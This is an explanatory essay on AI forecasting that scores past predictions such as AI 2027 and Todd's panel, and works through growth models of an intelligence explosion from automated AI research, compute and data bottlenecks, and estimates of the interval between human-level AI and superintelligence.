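In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to 70–90 percent. Some of the increase may come from dropping the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly wrong one on software fixes. They considered the scenario's account of early 2026, which is mostly about AI writing code, very accurate. Its account of the middle of the year was less accurate because, as far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort. Their biggest error was in how much the public would care about AI.

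In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo described what he expected from the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten, whose author later helped write *AI 2027*, says Kokotajlo got nearly everything right, though he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and it did so in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. The record is impressive, but many people write forecasts, and readers mostly go back to the ones that came true.

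*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by 2027. Three are on track, four are undecided, and one, that open-source models would fade, is clearly wrong.

### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts over 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and most company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

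| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
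| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about the two benchmarks than most of the panel, so the others missed by even more. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also expected low scores to rise by equal steps, when they were closer to doubling. A score that starts at 2 percent and gains two points at a time reaches 10 percent after four steps, while one that doubles each time reaches 32 percent.

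Todd's conclusion is probably right for the things he measured, but his method exaggerates it. He was writing in October 2026, and several of the forecasts were for the end of that year. Progress could already have exceeded a forecast that was too slow, but nobody could yet show that a forecast was too fast. For example, Todd's own forecast was $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies. He thinks this may be too high, but nobody can show that it was until the year is over.

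Todd's assessment also depends on his choice of questions, most of which concern mathematics, programming and revenue, where progress has been especially fast. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment so far. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but Naam looked at research tasks inside AI companies and found that it greatly overestimated what AI could do reliably. Both could be right, because a model can get much better at mathematics without becoming much more reliable at a job.

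The favourable verdict on company leaders is harder to check, because they rarely give probabilities or define exactly what they are predicting. Todd's rule is that something they promise in six months will take six to 18 months. It isn't clear whether this means AGI promised in three years would take three to four years, because leaders are at most a year late, or three to nine, because they take up to three times as long as promised. We can't tell which from a record of short-range promises. Elon Musk's missed prediction for 2025 is also hard to describe as only "slightly too optimistic".

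Other predictions are too vague to score. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre says humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines, and no outcome would clearly prove him wrong. The journalist Kevin Roose expected a company to claim it had created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. That prediction can be scored, but a company could make the claim without having built AGI.

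### What a track record can establish

Being good at predicting next year's benchmark scores doesn't seem to make someone good at predicting when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil differ greatly on when AGI will come, mainly because they disagree about what high benchmark scores mean. They could both correctly predict the same scores and still disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive.

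Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to come around 2030 or around 2050. A benchmark score then comes in high, which had a 60 percent chance if AGI is coming early and a 50 percent chance if it is coming late. The chance of the early date rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 55 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why even a large surprise may be weak evidence about AGI. The size of the surprise matters less than how much more likely it was under one view than the other.

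Ajeya Cotra, for example, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, yet her forecast for transformative AI had moved from 2050 to 2040 in two years. Predicting a benchmark score mostly requires judging how fast AI is improving, but predicting when AGI will arrive also requires knowing how much improvement is enough, which test scores haven't settled. Benchmark forecasters also see their results within a year or so and can correct their mistakes. AGI forecasters can't learn this way, because AGI can only arrive once, and Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that expert judgement gets much worse without such feedback. Sarma and colleagues likewise count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

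In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Catastrophic risk is a different question from when AGI will arrive, but people had hoped to use short-range accuracy as a guide to both.

The track record of AI forecasts is more useful for judging how uncertain a new forecast should be than for choosing its median. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers forecasting questions about AI and had them give ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the answer. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* reports that on a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. Both optimists and sceptics were overconfident on every question. Someone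 who has learned from this record should widen their forecast for AGI in both directions before moving its median.

The failure of early forecasts is a weak reason to expect AGI late, because Simon had no measured trend to extend and today's forecasters have several. But he also assumed that success on well-defined problems would carry over to everything else, and forecasters who use benchmarks to predict when AGI will arrive can make the same mistake. The recent underestimates are a good reason to expect rapid progress on tasks similar to those AI has already improved at, but a weaker reason to expect it on other tasks.

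A few forecasts about AGI itself can soon be checked. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and in late 2025 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6 percent. A hypothetical forecaster might have said 60 percent. If Anthropic's prediction fails, the evidence will favour the 6 percent forecast by a factor of 0.94 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. If it comes true, the evidence will favour the 60 percent forecast by a factor of ten.

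Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have been closer, but they will have given that outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

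## Could automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

Automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, but the evidence is too thin to show whether it would. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reached roughly that conclusion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September, and argued that governments should prepare anyway. Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

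Some of the shortest AGI forecasts depend on an intelligence explosion. Dwarkesh Patel, for example, expects automated researchers to develop the abilities that current models lack. They could do that quickly only if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder, and if millions of them could get much done with limited chips.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good made the original case in 1965. It has the form of a short proof:

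1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Each better machine could design a still better one.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good left the fourth step implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Even with that step, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50 percent better, that successor designs one 25 percent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. The machines would improve forever, but none would ever be 2.4 times as good as the first. The argument also leaves out how long each machine takes to design the next.

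The same gap remains if a company fully automates its AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, or if chips or data ran short. But Good's first premise is stronger than it has to be, since a Superhuman AI Researcher could start the same process.

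### One machine or a whole economy?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. He thought that a single AI project could build a system that improved its own design, and then leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours. He considered all earlier progress a poor guide to what would happen once a mind could redesign itself, because people had invented writing and computers without being able to redesign their own brains.

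He compared the process to a nuclear reactor. The chain reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one further fission, and keeps growing if it causes slightly more than one. He thought self-improvement would likewise either fizzle or explode. An outcome in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered very unlikely.

Hanson had also suggested that growth might one day speed up enormously, with the world economy doubling in a week to a month instead of about 15 years. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, because he thought most progress comes from a huge number of small innovations by different people, who trade and copy them. Tools have always helped people make better tools, yet no toolmaker has taken over the world that way. To do so, one project would have to out-innovate everyone else combined.

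They disagreed mainly about whether ability comes from a few deep insights, which one team could keep to itself, or from vast amounts of accumulated knowledge and equipment, most of which no single team could have. So far the second view, Hanson's, looks closer to the truth. Modern AI needs enormous amounts of data and hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and several companies have models of similar ability. If those companies keep copying one another's improvements, the feedback could sustain itself across the industry even if it is too weak to do so within any one company.

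But Hanson's scenario could turn into Yudkowsky's, because a company can use its best model internally before anyone else has it. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The leader's algorithms are then √3, or about 1.7, times as efficient as its rivals'. If progress became ten times as fast and rivals were still six months behind, the leader's algorithms would be 3⁵, or 243, times as efficient. Chan and colleagues worry about this too, because a modest lead could become decisive even if the leader did nothing to hold its rivals back.

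### When does progress speed up?

Most recent work on the question adapts a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency. When *A* doubles, developers can get the same ability from half the computation. The model is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *E*ˡ × *A*¹⁻ᵇ.

The left-hand side is the rate at which software improves. *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *l* is between 0 and 1 and describes how well extra effort adds up. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* is above 0 and describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate,

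*g* = *k* × *E*ˡ × *A*⁻ᵇ.

With a fixed number of human researchers, *g* falls as *A* rises. Farming, drug development and computer hardware fit this pattern, since a steady rate of progress in each has required more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *cA*, where *c* is a constant set by the number of chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

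*g* = *k* × *c*ˡ × *A*ˡ⁻ᵇ.

The growth rate now rises with *A* if *l* is greater than *b*. Economists usually write this condition as

*r* = *l* ÷ *b* > 1.

If *r* is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at regular intervals. Otherwise each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻ˡ times as long as the one before. In the table, *b* = 0.5 and the first doubling takes one unit of time.

| | *l* = 0.6, *r* = 1.2 | *l* = 0.5, *r* = 1 | *l* = 0.4, *r* = 0.8 |
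|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Time for 10 doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Time for 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| Time for all doublings | 14.9 | Infinite | Infinite |

If *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.933) = 14.9). If *r* = 0.8, software never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

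These numbers also weaken Yudkowsky's claim that the process must either fizzle or explode. Although he was right that *r* is unlikely to be exactly 1, progress looks fairly steady for a long time if *r* is anywhere near 1. Even a thousandfold gain takes less than twice as long with *r* = 0.8 as with *r* = 1.2.

The model covers only efficiency. As Ord points out, it describes a growing number of AI researchers who never get any smarter, so it could underestimate what AI would achieve if it also became more intelligent. Ord uses *r* differently, for the exponent 1 + *l* − *b*. The threshold is still 1, but the two examples would have values of 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1.2 and 0.8.

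### Why the doublings have to stop

An infinite number of doublings in a finite time is impossible in practice. With *r* = 1.2, the hundredth doubling would take about a thousandth as long as the first. If the first took six months, the hundredth would take under five hours, and no company could train, test and start using a new AI that quickly.

Ord defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, and shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, so the total improvement is finite however large each one is.

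Training runs can currently take three months or more. Companies can improve a model after its main training run instead of starting again, and more efficient algorithms shorten the run needed to reach a given ability. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either method could go.

Software also has limits. A program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can only become twice as fast, though researchers have improved other algorithms by many orders of magnitude. Ord therefore says the model may describe the early part of an S-shaped curve, and doubts that anyone working on the subject expects a literal infinity. An explosion that stopped after twenty doublings would still make AI software about a million times as efficient.

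Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*, for example, the number of digits in *A* grows exponentially, but *A* remains finite on every date. Ord considers this exact equation a rather special case, but thinks that allowing for generation time makes this kind of growth more likely.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* from past progress because software has improved at a fairly steady rate while research effort has grown. For *g* to stay constant, the effect of more effort must balance the effect of harder ideas, which means that

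*r* = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *E*.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, and that staff and chips for experiments have too. This gives log 3 ÷ log 3, or 1, exactly on the threshold. But estimates of efficiency growth vary a lot, so the table repeats the calculation for the other figures they list, with research effort still tripling every year.

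| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole training process | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | The whole training process | 2.10 |

Later stages of training have become much more important, so the last two rows are more relevant to today's AI, but their values differ by almost a factor of two.

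The best-known analysis is a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought. They argued that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had automated the work. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then built a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), which also covers the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. Both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so they are not independent evidence that *r* is high.

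Chan and colleagues cite a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If *b* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast only after software efficiency has doubled 33 times, a ten-billion-fold improvement. Software would probably reach some limit long before that. If *r* is 1.9, the same speed-up takes only seven or eight doublings, or about a 170-fold improvement. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed within the estimated range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, so this isn't an independent check on the Forethought analysis.

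All these estimates also come from a period when training computation was growing fast. Many algorithmic improvements help the largest AI models most, so a company with better algorithms but no additional chips might gain much less than the model assumes. But researchers may have found such improvements only because their computation was growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

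### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, mostly by training models. In 2024 only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computation went to the final training runs of released models. If automation multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold but the supply of chips stayed the same, many researchers would have no chips to run their experiments on.

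How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computation, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is low, extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. The table shows the increase in research effort if chips for experiments stay fixed, assuming labour and chips are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
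|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2 times the effort |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely many AI researchers could at most double the research effort. With an elasticity of 2, AI researchers could compensate for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully and getting more out of each one.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from changes in the relative price of labour and computation. If companies buy far more chips and hire fewer people whenever chips get cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion through software alone is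 impossible, according to Chan and colleagues.

A rough calculation shows why this assumption matters so much. OpenAI's researchers, in the survey that Tadepalli used, would give up 40 percent of their colleagues or 30 percent of their computing power for the latest AI. If those losses are equally bad and the elasticity is 1, labour accounts for *a* of the research effort and computation for the rest, where

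0.6ᵃ = 0.7¹⁻ᵃ, so *a* = 0.41.

If small experiments remain informative, better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to *A*, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If experiments have to stay as large as before, only labour grows, and *r* has to be above 1 ÷ 0.41, or 2.4, for progress to accelerate, which is higher than any of the estimates above.

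Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and better research might improve those predictions. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so a company that relied on small experiments might waste its largest training runs.

OpenAI's use of computation suggests that AI labour is becoming more valuable compared with experiments. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research computation used to run coding AI internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, so it might still have been small after the increase. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give different teams random amounts of labour and computation and compare their progress. A much cheaper test would be to ask managers how much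 faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

A shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily stop the feedback for good. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider two other feedback loops, in which AI improves the design of chips or increases their production. AI companies can also use their growing revenue to buy more chips. These loops are slower because factories and data centres take time to build, but they could keep progress accelerating after software alone had reached a limit.

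### Work that AI can't speed up

Besides chips, tasks that are hard to automate could also limit the speed of research. If AI makes 90 percent of research infinitely fast and the other 10 percent takes as long as before, research becomes only ten times as fast. Tom Davidson and three economists found in 2026 that very fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

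Partial automation could instead cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can only improve one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computation to zero, training will still need half as much computation as before, and progress will stall until somebody improves the other process. AI will probably be most useful where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less useful for designing new kinds of network.

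Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress from training on text. Models can generate their own practice problems in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, programming and parts of AI research. This is harder in biology, because experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

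An explosion might therefore be confined to a narrow range of abilities. AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms while improving only slowly at work that requires judgement or experience of the physical world. An intelligence explosion could then happen without soon producing AGI, and Patel's forecast would fail even though he was right about the feedback. But a narrow system might also discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which could quickly make its abilities much broader.

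### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the feedback can already sustain itself. By "self-sustaining" they mean that AI would keep accelerating its own progress even if companies stopped adding people and chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per point of ability × points of ability gained from better algorithms > 1.

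They take the return to research to be 1, as above. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points. Each point then has to increase research effort by about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15 percent.

To estimate the actual increase, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. Using natural logarithms,

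log 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087,

or about 9 percent per point. On these figures, the feedback is only a little over half as strong as it would have to be. The calculation is generous to AI in one way, because it treats a self-reported productivity gain as a gain in the whole company's research effort. But it averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, so the latest points may have been worth more than 9 percent. The four-fold figure also comes from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose score they use.

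Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. If the product of the three quantities is *G*, and other inputs to research keep growing at the same rate, feedback eventually makes progress 1 ÷ (1 − *G*) times as fast. Here *G* is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, which gives a factor of 2.3. If the true productivity gain were two-fold, *G* would be 0.28 and the factor 1.4. So even if METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled, the feedback may not be self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold and adds that AI research could cross it before anyone notices an acceleration.

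In a July 2026 note for METR about an earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose". They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

More recent reports from Anthropic might even suggest that AI has crossed the threshold, which requires AI to double research effort for every 4.5 points it gains on the index. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5. If the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, the feedback would be above the threshold, but only if those informal Slack polls are reliable.

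A better estimate would require knowing how AI companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this. OpenAI and Anthropic, where Pachocki and Clark work, could publish their own figures without waiting for a law.

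## How long after human-level AI might a singularity come?

Estimates of the interval range from a few months to several decades. Short estimates assume that automated AI research speeds itself up and needs little from the outside world, while long ones assume that AI has to wait for experiments, factories and institutions.

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters measure the interval between different start and end points. Ray Kurzweil puts 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 experts a similar question in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts has asked its own version. Tom Davidson modelled the interval in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, and Eli Lifland estimated it with the AI Futures Project's model.

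| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | Machines a billion times as powerful as all human minds | 16 years |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | AI greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
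| Davidson, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive work | AI could automate all of it | Median 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

The AI Impacts survey measures from HLMI, which includes physical work, so its interval starts late. By then AI might already be far better than people at mental work, which should make the remaining time short, yet the survey's interval is one of the longest. None of the intervals in the last five rows ends at a singularity in the sense of social upheaval. A superintelligence could exist for a while before it changed much outside the company that built it.

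### Kurzweil's sixteen years

Kurzweil got his two dates by extrapolating the falling price of computation. He put the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2020. He thought scientists would then need most of the 2020s to work out the brain's methods from detailed scans, so he predicted human-level AI in 2029.

For the singularity, he assumed that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and that people would spend $1 trillion a year on computation. So

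new machines each year: 10²⁶ × 10⁹ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

all human brains: 10¹⁰ people × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶.

The machines built in one year would then have a billion times the capacity of all living people. Kurzweil considered that a profound enough change to call the singularity, but he could equally have chosen a ratio of a million, which would have given an earlier date. His interval doesn't depend on how quickly an AI could improve itself.

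Kurzweil's estimate depends on the price of computation falling extremely fast. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months between 2020 and 2045. If computation per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, this would take 83 years. Better algorithms make the estimate somewhat more plausible. If they become three times as efficient each year while the price of computation falls by a quarter, a dollar buys four times as much effective computation each year, and the same gain takes about 17 years. But Kurzweil was counting hardware, so he would be right partly by luck.

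### From human level to far beyond it

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for a short interval most carefully, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It has three stages:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI of that kind, then AI as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse will follow soon after.

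Each stage assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the AI. Chalmers defends the second stage by arguing that people will probably create AI with a method they can improve. Training a neural network is such a method, because people can use a larger network or better algorithms. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to make their next child a genius. The third stage requires each increase in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument omits this assumption, which may be false.

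Chalmers also meant something quite modest by "soon", namely within decades. Yudkowsky had been much bolder in 1996. He supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research and that the researchers run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year because the researchers think twice as fast, and so on. All the doublings together take

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

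This treats the researchers' thinking as the only thing that takes time, so it gives no time to building the faster computers.

Another argument is that human intelligence may cover only a small part of the possible range, so AI would pass through it quickly. AISafety.info, a site that introduces people to AI risk, points out that in chess and Go, AI went from matching the best players to being far stronger within years (about a year and a half in Go). But chess programs had taken thirty years to get from club player to world champion level. If AI research is like chess in this respect, AI could take decades to get from the level of an average researcher to that of the best. Language models have passed through the human range much faster, though at very different times in different subjects.

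Surveyed experts mostly expected a gradual transition. On the AI Impacts figures, the chance of AI vastly better than people reaches 50 percent between 17 and 24 years after HLMI, depending on how one interpolates between the two-year and thirty-year estimates. Respondents thought a broader acceleration more likely, giving a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster (for example, tenfold) within two years of HLMI and an 80 percent chance within thirty. These forecasts are compatible because a billion machines no cleverer than a good engineer could speed up technology enormously.

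The catastrophic-risk researcher Seth Baum, with Ben and Ted Goertzel, instead asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI about a series of milestones. The median dates for an even chance of success were 2030 for a third-grader's abilities, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. The respondents agreed little on the order, except that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the others. With so few respondents, the gaps between the dates mean little. The disagreement about order is more interesting, since AI passed versions of the Turing test years ago and still can't do everything a child can.

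### A long approach and a short last step

Davidson's model explains how AI could take years to approach human level and then far surpass it within months. He measures from the point when AI could "readily" automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that employers would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

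The model divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train the 20-percent AI. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. If effective compute grows by half a factor of ten each year, the gap takes

4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

Modeling more carefully how people invest in chips and research raises this to 12 years. Then letting AI do part of the research as soon as it can cuts the interval to five years, and allowing for uncertainty about all the inputs brings the median to about three.

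Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first factor of ten takes two years and that AI's help halves the time for each one after it. The four factors then take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75 years. The first takes more than half of that time, and progress during it would not look very sudden. The next factor of ten, which brings AI beyond human level, takes between six and seven weeks.

Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, then adjusted the results by judgement because the model leaves out sudden breakthroughs and delays in training and deployment.

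| Time from 20% to 100% automation, in years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, model | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| AI research and hardware, model | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Whole economy, Davidson's judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| AI research and hardware, Davidson's judgement | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Automating AI research takes longer because it probably starts earlier. In many of the runs, AI has automated most of that research by the time it can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work.

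The durations also depend heavily on how much computation AGI requires. Davidson gave a 25 percent chance that the step from 20 to 100 percent would take less than a year if the median requirement was 10³⁶ operations at 2020 efficiency, and a 40 percent chance if it was 10³¹. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's best AI to AGI, so a lower requirement leaves less room for a slow approach. In the earlier worked example, developers starting in 2025 would meet a requirement of 10³¹ in 1.6 years, so the whole approach would have to fit into that time. Forecasters who move their AGI dates much earlier should therefore usually predict a shorter approach as well.

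Since 2023, effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as Davidson assumed. At that rate, the 10,000-fold increase would take about four years even without extra help from AI. But growth will probably slow around the end of the decade, so a slow approach that starts late could take much longer.

Davidson's best guess is that the last step, from AGI to superintelligence, would take less than a year. AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort produced ten times the progress, software would double ten times in a year, a thousandfold improvement. But if progress grows as the 0.6 power of effort, as in the earlier examples, ten times the effort makes progress only four times as fast, and software improves 16-fold in a year. Ideas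 getting harder to find would reduce that further. Companies might run far more than ten times as many AI researchers, so Davidson could still be right, but he said this step wasn't the focus of his work.

### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project divides this transition into stages. Once an Automated Coder exists, the time to a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good the AI's research taste already is, how fast that taste improves, and how much research gains from faster coding when experiments still require chips. After that, the simulations vary enormously. In some, superintelligence follows within months because improvements in taste alone make each doubling of ability quicker than the last. In others, the acceleration dies out, and superintelligence arrives only once there is more computing power.

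With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43 percent within three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent for his own forecast. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and it doesn't account for companies switching to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo trusted the model less about takeoff than about timelines because so few people had studied takeoff.

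The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies a shorter interval, because it gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. For example, a forecaster might give the Superhuman AI Researcher a 70 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and the more general AI a 50 percent chance. Since the general AI almost certainly can't come first, this forecaster must give it a 71 percent chance (50 ÷ 70) of following by the end of 2027 if the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives that year. If the Superhuman AI Researcher is equally likely to arrive in any month, the typical wait between the two must be well under six months.

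### How Christiano's forecast changed

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method that made ChatGPT usable, was for years the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In a 2018 essay, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was competition, which he thought would lead somebody to build a slightly worse AI, and people to use it, before anyone built one that transformed the economy.

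Critics argued that a small improvement might suddenly make AI enormously more capable, since human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees' brains, yet people have built cities and chimpanzees haven't. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so they probably wouldn't overlook such a large gain until the last moment.

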